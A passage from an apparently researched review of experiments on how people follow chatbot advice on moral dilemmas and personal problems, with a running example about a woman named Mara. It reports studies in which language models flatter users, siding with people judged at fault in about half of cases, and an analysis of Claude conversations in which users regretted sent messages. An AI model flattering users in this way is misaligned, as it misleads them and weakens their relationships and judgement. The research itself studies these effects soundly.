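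These results come from only 767 of the participants (41%). As planned, the researchers excluded everyone who couldn't afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. This makes sense if the aim is to study people who registered the advice, but it could exaggerate the effect. Someone who disagreed with the advice might misremember it as matching their own view, and excluding such people would make the advice seem more influential than it was.

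### Whether people noticed the influence

Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said yes. The researchers infer that people underestimate how much ChatGPT influences them.

The 80% figure doesn't show this by itself. Suppose 44% of people would have approved of pushing the stranger without advice. ChatGPT's advice then raised approval by 19 points in one group and lowered it by 19 in the other, so it need only have changed the answers of about a fifth of the participants. The other four-fifths could truthfully say they would have judged the same way without it. With two equal groups, the average shift is 19 points for any starting figure between 25% and 63%.

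The researchers got better evidence, though, by using participants' own reports to work out what everyone's judgement would have been without advice. A significant gap remained for both cases and both sources, and it shrank significantly only for the moral adviser in the bridge case. If the 20% who said they would have judged differently had been the people whom the advice moved, reversing their answers would have brought the 63% down to 43% and the 25% up to 45%, almost closing the gap. So even if about the right number of people reported being influenced, many of them were apparently not the ones whose answers had changed.

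This supports the conclusion that people are bad at telling whether advice has affected them, which differs slightly from the researchers' own conclusion. Some participants may also have wanted to seem independent. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Nobody gave a judgement before reading the advice, and no group went without it, so the researchers couldn't check any individual's answer.

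The finding matters most for reflective endorsement, because people can't meaningfully approve of an influence they haven't noticed. Krügel and colleagues didn't ask whether participants approved of having been influenced.

### Whether following the advice was a mistake

Krügel and colleagues say that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgement. Their experiment shows that the advice changed people's judgements, but it can't show that the advice made those judgements worse, because philosophers still disagree about the bridge case. Some people who followed the advice may have moved closer to the right answer.

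The researchers' underlying objection is that the advice was arbitrary. Since ChatGPT could as easily have recommended the opposite, its recommendation to push the stranger was no evidence that pushing was right. But the participants read only one answer and could not have known this from it. Given what they knew, they may have been reasonable to give some weight to a well-phrased argument from someone described as a moral adviser.

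The result also suggests a problem with value consistency. Because advice was assigned at random, participants whose values already favoured one answer could have received the opposite recommendation, and it probably led some of them away from their own values. However, the researchers didn't measure those values, and many participants may have had no settled view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge.

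### How consistent newer chatbots are

In their 2025 paper, Krügel and colleagues reported that ChatGPT now reliably recognised the trolley problem and recommended neither option. This is weak evidence of its consistency on other dilemmas, because the trolley problem is famous and developers can easily train a model to handle it carefully.

Later tests with less familiar questions still found contradictions. In a 2025 paper in PNAS, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave several language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moral dilemmas with the question worded in opposite ways. Most models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. People who answered the same questions showed no such bias. The researchers found the same with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. Their comparisons suggest that the bias arises when developers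 fine-tune models to work as chatbots.

Advice can also depend on who is asking. In *ELEPHANT*, another 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues described moral conflicts to language models from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. If Mara's father described her plans to her chatbot, it might tell him he was right to want her at home.

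Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so these figures may not hold for the chatbots people use at the end of 2026. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises the possibility that ChatGPT's moral leanings change between versions, and the same may be true of other models. Someone with a serious question can check whether their chatbot's advice changes when they reword the question or tell the other side of the story.

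### Advice with and without reasons

People might follow a chatbot because its arguments convince them. To test this, Krügel and colleagues repeated the bridge case in May 2023 with 1,269 people who passed the same checks. They used two of ChatGPT's original answers, one for the sacrifice and one against it. Half the participants read a full answer, and the other half read only the recommendation, without the arguments.

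| Stated source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved when advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Removing the argument made no significant difference for either source, though participants found advice with an argument more plausible. The researchers suggest that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a distressing choice. *Justification optional*, a later version of the paper, presents this explanation more tentatively.

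The researchers also think people justify their decision afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT's full answer gave their adviser less moral authority than those who followed the "moral advisor" did (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they found the same text more plausible (4.31 against 3.79). The researchers think people who couldn't use the adviser's authority to justify their judgement told themselves that the argument was good.

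The researchers didn't measure distress or relief, so they haven't tested this explanation directly. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) provides some indirect support for it. In two studies with 1,925 people in total, those who were more afraid of making wrong decisions were more easily influenced by both ChatGPT and experts, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI. Ikeda also found that some decisions were resistant to advice, particularly those based on negative emotions.

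A simpler explanation is that participants could think of the missing argument themselves. Anyone who reads that it is right to sacrifice one person to save five can see why someone might think so. The experiment may therefore show little about dilemmas where the reasons are less obvious, such as whether Mara must still keep her promise now that her father has chosen his own carer.

An adviser's credentials may matter as little as its arguments. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023) summarises three earlier experiments in which about 1,600 people had to choose between friendship and duty. In one, the researchers told participants that an algorithm had based its advice on the judgements of convicted criminals, and the algorithm still influenced them no less than an impartial human adviser did.

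These results give reason to worry that advice replaces people's own deliberation, but they are inconclusive. People who adopt a recommendation given without reasons by an unknown source seem to be deferring to it, but some of them may have thought the case through and agreed.

### Promises, laptops and potted plants

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate deferring to advice from weighing reasons, using dilemmas that people might bring to a chatbot. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote one argument for keeping the promise and another for taking the higher price.

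In their first study, 189 people in Britain read six such dilemmas, each with selfish or altruistic advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a fictional philosopher with a doctorate. People who read the selfish advice placed their answers about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale than those who read the altruistic advice. The stated source made no significant difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

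In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered again after reading its advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless advice while they were trying it out. For example, it advised one person who asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. All participants then read a sensible argument about the original dilemma. Their answers moved in the direction of the advice, and the useless advice made little difference to how much they were influenced. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, the preprint of their first experiment, Krügel and colleagues had cited evidence that people become careful about AI after seeing it make mistakes, but these participants apparently did not.

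Participants may have had a good reason to ignore the chatbot's poor record. Landes and colleagues point out that a good argument is just as good when it comes from an untrustworthy adviser, so participants could have been judging the argument on its merits. The third study makes this less likely. In it, the chatbot supported its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than no reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the recommendation less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide separately whether to defer to each answer, and do so if it seems good enough.

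This would only weakly meet one condition of preserved deliberation. People who reject absurd reasons would turn down some bad advice, but they might accept a flawed argument that sounds plausible, which a chatbot is more likely to produce. The participants also had nothing at stake. They moved a slider to show what somebody should do about a laptop, and the researchers didn't observe whether participants kept real promises of their own.

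### When two advisers disagree

People often have more than one adviser. In the doctoral dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), 361 people in Germany, many of them students, read two pieces of advice on each of four dilemmas. Two dilemmas involved sacrificing some people to save others, and two were everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping someone. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but for each dilemma Wolff attributed one piece to an AI and the other to a person, whose photograph appeared beside it. Wolff also varied whether the two pieces agreed.

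When the advisers agreed, 61% to 68% of participants gave the answer they recommended, depending on the dilemma. Wolff randomized the direction of the advice, so about half the participants would have matched it even if they had ignored it. A rate of 65% means that the share of participants choosing a given option differed by about 30 percentage points between opposite recommendations.

When the advisers disagreed, participants sided with the AI 46% to 52% of the time and with the person 44% to 52% of the time, and the rest chose neither option. They tended to follow whichever adviser they rated as more helpful. But they gave these ratings after deciding, and Wolff acknowledges that they may have found an adviser helpful because it agreed with them. In the sacrificial dilemmas, participants were also more likely to side with the person if they were the same sex as that person or felt similar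 to them.

A recommendation therefore seems to lose much of its influence when a person also hears a conflicting one. If Mara had read the case for staying alongside the case for going, she might have relied on her own leanings. Wolff didn't record participants' views or values beforehand, so the study can't show whether their choices fitted their values better when the advice conflicted.

### People who had already decided

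In another of Wolff's studies, 356 people made a decision, read advice for or against it, and then said whether they would decide the same way again. The demographic tables for the two studies are almost identical, so many of the same people may have taken part in both.

People switched in 85 of the 569 cases (15%) where the advice opposed their initial decision. The rate was 17% for advice from a person and 13% for advice from an AI, which isn't a significant difference. Some of them might have switched anyway, since a few people did so even after reading advice that supported their decision.

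The content of the advice mattered more than its source. In the bridge case, 10 of the 31 people who had approved of pushing the stranger changed their minds when advised against it, compared with only 5 of the 103 who had disapproved and were advised to push. People were also more willing to give up a selfish decision for an altruistic one than the reverse. Wolff suggests that advice in line with social norms gives people a respectable reason to change their minds, though participants may also have wanted to look good.

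In the second study by Landes and colleagues, by contrast, selfish advice changed people's answers more than altruistic advice did. Participants may have started nearer the altruistic end of the scale and so had more room to move toward the selfish end. The two studies also measured change differently. Wolff counted reversed decisions, while Landes and colleagues measured movement on a slider.

Wolff claims that even people who kept to their decision moved towards the advice when they answered on a slider. The comparison doesn't support this. Altruistic advice opposed the decision only if people had first decided selfishly, and selfish advice only if they had decided altruistically, so the two groups differed before they read any advice. Nobody had used the slider beforehand either, so there was no earlier answer from which to measure movement.

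The low rate of switching still contrasts with Krügel and colleagues' results, where most people who read advice to push the stranger approved of pushing. Forming a provisional view first, one of the conditions of preserved deliberation, may protect people from arbitrary advice. The experiments differ in language, wording and participants, so only a study that randomly varied whether people decided first could confirm this. Forming a view first might also make people less likely to follow good advice.

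### Distrusting the adviser and liking the advice

Even if people follow AI and human advisers about equally, they don't trust them equally. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones. They still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it followed moral rules instead of aiming at the best overall result.

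According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people trust an AI less when it makes utilitarian decisions, which aim for the greatest overall benefit even if someone suffers for it. People also expect AI to make more such decisions. The distrust extends beyond moral questions. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated advice as lower in quality and less authentic when they knew ChatGPT had written it than when they thought a person had.

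Raees and Papangelis distinguish between trust and reliance. A questionnaire about trust would suggest that people are in little danger of relying too much on AI for moral advice, but in the experiments they relied on it about as much as on advice from a person.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared AI advice with that of a respected human adviser. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 answer them in his style. In a pilot study, members of the public, business students, and an expert panel of academics and clergy rated GPT-4's and Appiah's answers as about equally useful without knowing who had written them. When they had to pick the more useful of two answers, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6%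 for the public and 55.5% for the experts, but there were too few experts to show a clear preference.

The main experiment, with 642 people, tested whether seeing the advice reduces the aversion to AI. Participants who saw only the dilemmas preferred a human expert to an AI in 72.6% of cases. Those who read both answers with their sources preferred Appiah's answer to GPT-4's in 53.2% of cases, and those who read them without the sources did so in 46.3%. The fall from 72.6% to 53.2% is hard to interpret because, as Meincke and colleagues note, the question had changed from whom people would like to ask to which answer was more useful. The fall from 53.2% to 46.3% is a fairer test and suggests that knowing the sources raised the preference for Appiah's answers by about seven percentage points.

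A preference for GPT-4's answers doesn't show that the answers were better moral advice. Appiah himself attributes the preference to the AI being persuasive and having found a "cultural average", according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school. If he is right, its advice may appeal to most readers but suit someone with unusual values badly, so its popularity is weak evidence of value consistency. The ratings are slightly better evidence of reflective endorsement, since people compared two answers before choosing. But the advice they approved was for a stranger's problem, and none of them had acted on it.

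The survey by Zheng and colleagues found that religious people ask chatbots for moral advice more often. Participants who saw chatbots as trusted moral authorities also asked them more often, but this trust explained less of the link with religious practice than a general habit of seeking moral advice did. General respect for authority explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for these two factors. Because they measured everything at one time, they can't tell whether people ask chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them by asking. They also didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice, and people who consult several advisers might compare their reasons or just adopt the answer they like best.

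## Trials of advice on people's own problems

In several recent trials, researchers used participants' own problems instead of invented dilemmas, and in some they later asked the participants what they had done.

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one of these trials in July 2025 with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions, such as whether they had chosen the wrong career or had ever felt betrayed, to help them settle on a problem. Most then discussed the problem for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and said whether they had followed its advice.

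The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. For eight of them, the researchers varied whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, asked for specific, actionable advice, or included the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest.

Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. Neither of the other two instructions made a clear difference.

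### What following means

The 75.6% figure may overstate the share of people whose behaviour the chatbot changed. It comes from participants' own reports, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misremembered or given the answer that made them look good. Even an accurate "yes" doesn't necessarily mean that someone relied on the advice, since some people were probably going to do what the chatbot suggested anyway. Someone who received ten suggestions could also truthfully say yes after acting on only the easiest.

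The control group shows how readily people say yes. Nobody had instructed its chatbot to give advice, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. A keen gardener who hears that she might try growing herbs and buys a pot of basil the next weekend has followed the advice, but she might well have bought it anyway.

The groups received different advice about different things, so the 16-point difference between them (75.6 versus 59.5) doesn't measure the influence of personal advice. The chatbots that discussed personal problems also made more suggestions, so participants had more to choose from. People who found the advice surprising were more likely to follow it, which suggests real influence, because surprising advice is less likely to be something they already planned to do. But the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, so other differences between people could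 explain this.

A fairly simple change to the design would measure influence directly. The chatbot could write a suggestion for every participant but show it to only a random half, and the researchers could later ask everyone whether they had done what it suggested. If 75% of those who saw their suggestion had done it, compared with 60% of those who didn't see theirs, then seeing the suggestion changed the behavior of about 15 in every 100 people.

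### Following high-stakes advice

Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model grade the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed high-stakes advice, about the same share as followed low-stakes advice. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems, but 62% still followed it on problems they described as very severe. The researchers infer that people don't rely less on a chatbot when the stakes are higher.

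This is worrying for decisions like Mara's, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Very few conversations were rated at the highest stakes, and the results are also compatible with people following advice somewhat less often as the stakes rose. Following advice just as often when the stakes are high isn't always a mistake either, since people should follow high-stakes advice such as "see a doctor about that lump". A separate model checked every message and blocked those it classed as potentially harmful, so participants saw little bad advice, and the trial can't show how many of them would have followed it.

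### No lasting gain in well-being

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up. About 6–8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety.

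People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, and when asked whether it had made them feel better, they gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale. This does not show that the advice was good, because people in the control group who followed advice about their hobbies gained at least as much. Hobby advice, such as a suggestion to grow herbs, is unlikely to have solved their personal problems, so some people were probably ready to make changes, or inclined to give positive answers, whatever the advice was about.

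The advice may still have had some value, despite the lack of a measured gain. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped a little compared with none. Two or three weeks is also a short time to judge advice about a career or a marriage. Personal details seem to have helped, since people whose chatbot had them reported higher well-being at the follow-up than those whose chatbot didn't, but even they did no better than the control group.

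### Flattering advice about quarrels

Chatbots tend to take the user's side when asked whether the user was wrong in a personal conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

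The researchers then ran three experiments to test how this sycophancy affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Afterwards, all participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and whether they should apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after an approving reply than after a disapproving one.

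| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how friendly the reply sounded | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real past conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had a view of what had happened. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving one.

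People nevertheless rated the approving chatbot's replies as better and trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. As in the trolley experiments, telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not significantly reduce its influence.

Participants also didn't seem to recognise the flattery. They described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. This may be because chatbots often express approval in neutral-sounding language. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

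### Whether the flattery or the disapproval had the effect

These experiments compare two extremes. In the live experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the two groups could have come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

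Later work suggests that the criticism accounts for much of the gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that stayed impartial and described several perspectives. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a separate three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than those with a neutral one. Neither study repeated Cheng and colleagues' measure of willingness to make amends, so neither overturns their result.

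For someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all, the most useful comparison is between asking and not asking. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) allows this comparison. Each participant made ten decisions, some without any conversation, some after talking to a chatbot about as sycophantic as ordinary products, and some after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in the option they were leaning towards.

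It is also unclear how many of these people owed anyone an apology. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had decided that the participant was in the wrong, and the researchers treated that majority opinion as the correct answer. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the paper, they accept that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison. They had no verdict on the real conflicts, and had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong. The disapproving chatbot would have told them otherwise whatever they said, so relying on it could have been as much of a mistake as relying on the flattering one.

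### Three weeks of advice

People often return to the same chatbot, so the effects of a single conversation may be a poor guide to those of regular use. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

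People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than that of people who used the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to participants comparing the people they knew with the chatbot, which they felt understood them almost as well.

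The differences are small, and the one in satisfaction is hard to interpret because the researchers measured satisfaction every week but surveyed the control group only at the beginning and end. Flattery may have made people less satisfied, or the neutral chatbot may have made them more satisfied. The three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being, so a trial that measured only well-being would have missed the other differences.

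A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how a chatbot could displace other advisers. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to get a friend, relative or partner to understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough. If Mara felt this way after asking about the job, she might be less likely to discuss it with her father, who knows things about the situation that the chatbot doesn't.

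In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and assigned some of them to personal topics. Before and after the 28 days, all participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The researchers concluded that emotional support from AI shifts these preferences even in people who didn't choose to receive it.

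Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said theirs was the most objective. The result is weak evidence that people would endorse their preference on reflection, because participants weren't told which chatbot was designed to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like such a chatbot less once they know.

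### Answers in place of "I don't know"

It is sometimes best to leave a hard question open for a while. Access to AI seems to make people less willing to do this, at least on factual questions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the chatbot nearly always got wrong, and always let participants decline to answer.

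In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 points to 76. When a correct answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, people consulted the AI a little less and got more answers right, but they still rarely declined to answer. The results were similar whether people had to ask for the advice or it appeared automatically.

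Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and they may have reasonably expected a good answer. It is more troubling that, with an answer always available, people hardly ever treated it as one more piece of uncertain evidence.

For Mara, the equivalent of "I don't know" is "I'm not ready to decide". She might need to say this until she has spoken to her father. A confident recommendation could make it harder to say, though the film experiments don't show that it would. People can easily accept not knowing the colour of a uniform, but an unmade decision about a parent may trouble them for weeks. That could make them either more eager for a recommendation or more suspicious of one.

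### Judging advice before anyone follows it

Another way to evaluate advice is to ask experienced people to judge it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two popular human replies to each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline with replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. People used to giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, ranked the replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked both models above the most popular human reply, and by a wider margin when asked which reply would do the most good in the long run.

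GPT-4o also did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so a generally more capable model doesn't necessarily give advice that people rate more highly. After a language model revised the replies, the human ones did best overall, while GPT-4o's did best on expected long-term benefit.

These are predictions about advice that nobody followed. Self-discipline is also relatively easy to advise on, because the posters have mostly decided what they want and need help doing it. A counsellor can probably tell whether a plan for getting up earlier is realistic, but couldn't rank "go" and "stay" for Mara without knowing how much each life would mean to her. Kumar and colleagues' raters judged whether replies suited the poster, but only from what the poster had written.

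### Whether a good outcome can replace a correct answer

Well-being is the most obvious substitute for an answer key, but the trials show its limits. It can miss real changes, such as the shift in whom people turn to for advice. It can also mislead on moral questions. If Mara has a duty to stay, keeping her promise might still leave her tired and disappointed for years, and a trial that scored her well-being would count the advice to stay as a failure. The trial also wouldn't measure her father's well-being. Well-being is most useful as a warning. If far more of one chatbot's users became depressed than another's, that would be serious evidence against the first chatbot, whatever its users had decided.

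None of these trials reports whether people regretted what they did. In a randomised trial, misfortunes such as a parent's sudden death should affect both groups about equally, so a difference in average regret would be hard to attribute to bad luck. But a chatbot that merely reassured people could still score well on regret.

One advantage of measuring repaired relationships is that somebody else can confirm them. Mara's sister knows whether she received an apology and whether it helped. But some relationships are better left unrepaired, and a chatbot that persuaded a woman to apologise to a partner who threatens her would score well on this measure. Researchers could recruit both people in a conflict and ask independent readers who had heard both sides which of them, if either, owed an apology. A good chatbot would increase apologies from people who owed one without increasing them from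 people who didn't. The readers would still be acting as an expert panel, but they would have heard from both people, which a chatbot usually hasn't.

### What a trial of each standard would measure

A trial of any of the three standards would have to record more before the conversation than these trials did.

| Standard | Before the advice | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | How much the person wants a recommendation to count | Whether they approve of having relied on it once they know what other runs advised |
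| Value consistency | Their priorities and firm limits, asked about in several ways | What they decided, and whether it fits |
| Preserved deliberation | Which way they lean and why | Whether they can apply their reasons to a changed case, spot planted flaws and decide the next question unaided |

An earlier record of people's priorities could also help explain why they follow personalised advice more often. Luettgau and colleagues think people did so because the advice suited their circumstances better, but they may have done so because a chatbot that knew about them seemed more trustworthy. In that case, personalisation would lead people to follow more advice without making decisions that fitted their values any better. Researchers could test this by adapting the design of *Tailored to you* (2026), in which people talked to a chatbot about relationships over five days. One group's chatbot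 received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in at the start, and a third's received neither. If the questionnaire covered people's priorities, researchers could compare how often each group's later decisions fitted those priorities.

Researchers testing for preserved deliberation should also let people say they haven't decided yet. Luettgau and colleagues asked whether participants had followed the advice, and someone who was still thinking it over could only say no. Postponing a decision might show good judgement or avoidance, so researchers would need to ask what the person was waiting for. "I want to talk to my father first" is a better sign of good judgement than "I keep going back and forth".

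A useful trial would also have to last long enough for people to act. Mara might spend three months working out her notice before she left, so a three-week trial would end while she was still living near her father.

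## Records of real conversations with chatbots

In the trials, researchers chose the chatbots and often wrote their instructions. Company logs and people's own chat histories show what users ask outside a study. But these records have no comparison group, and they usually don't show what happened after the conversation.

The largest study of this kind covers 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues searched them for signs that Claude was *disempowering* its users. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values.

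Anthropic illustrates this with someone thinking of quitting their job. A chatbot could mislead them about which other jobs would suit them, or get them to put pay and titles ahead of the creative work they really care about. It could also write a cover letter that stresses qualifications they aren't confident in, and they could send the letter unchanged.

Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Moral deskilling would count only if it left someone less able to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

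### Rating what a conversation could do

Transcripts rarely show a user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated *disempowerment potential*, or how far a conversation could lead to one of these three results. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so the potential for harm exists even if the doctor never misuses this power.

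Each conversation received a separate rating for beliefs, value judgements and actions, from none to severe.

| What the chatbot could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It lets a minor error pass | It supports a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks its opinion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user treats its moral judgement as better than their own |
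| Actions | The user asks for input but keeps the decision | The user regularly hands over significant decisions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life |

A conversation can get a moderate rating even if the user asks only one question. In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants to study art, but their parents want them to study engineering. The chatbot replies that the parents are right and the user should listen to them. The rating is moderate because the answer is very confident and the choice could shape the user's life. By the same reasoning, Mara's conversation might get a mild rating if the chatbot tentatively recommended going, and a moderate one if it declared that she had already done enough for her father.

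Neither rating would depend on whether going suited her. The definition of disempowerment resembles value consistency, but the ratings for value judgements and actions mostly measure how much of a decision the user hands over to the chatbot, which is closer to preserved deliberation. Someone who constantly asked for verdicts would score badly even if every verdict fitted their values.

The scale could also miss some harmful advice. If a user says that a colleague behaved badly and the chatbot agrees, the guidelines don't count this as distorting a value judgement, because the user had already made the judgement. But in the experiments on sycophancy, this kind of agreement made people less willing to apologise.

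### How reliable the ratings are

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated these and summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers could describe patterns without reading what users had written.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 other conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus matched the person's rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one step of it in 96%. Being within one step is a lenient standard, because on a four-step scale a classifier that rated everything "moderate" would be more than one step off only when the right answer was "none".

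Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often Opus wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. If it did so once in 2,000 conversations, it would produce about 750 false cases, slightly more than the total it rated severe for value judgements. But in a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential, which would make the published rates too low. The ratings are therefore more useful for comparing subjects than for estimating exact numbers.

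### Where the ratings were highest

Opus rated the potential as severe in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, though the figure is closer to 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate was about 5% for health and below 1% for software development.

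The 8% is much higher than the overall figures partly because it includes moderate cases, and partly because about 40% of all conversations are about software development, where there is little to distort. The 8% also includes cases where the chatbot only supported a false belief, so it isn't the share of people who let Claude make their relationship decisions.

In the cases involving value judgements, Claude most often judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In those involving actions, it most often wrote complete messages for the user to send. In one group of conversations, which lasted 50 or 100 exchanges, Claude told users what to write to a love interest, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Users nearly always asked for such help and rarely objected to what they got. Anthropic concludes that Claude is mostly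 going along with people who give up their own judgement, rather than pushing them in some direction.

### Messages people regretted sending

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. For actions, Opus counted a conversation only if it showed that the user had done something because of Claude and either regretted it or felt that it didn't reflect their own judgement. About 270 conversations (0.018%) met both conditions. Many of these users had sent a partner, former partner or relative a message that Claude had written or coached them through, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

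These remarks are among the few direct signs in real conversations that people, on reflection, don't endorse their reliance on a chatbot. Some users may have regretted only the result, such as being blocked by the person they wrote to. But "it wasn't me" is a complaint about letting a chatbot speak for them, and it could be justified even if the message had worked.

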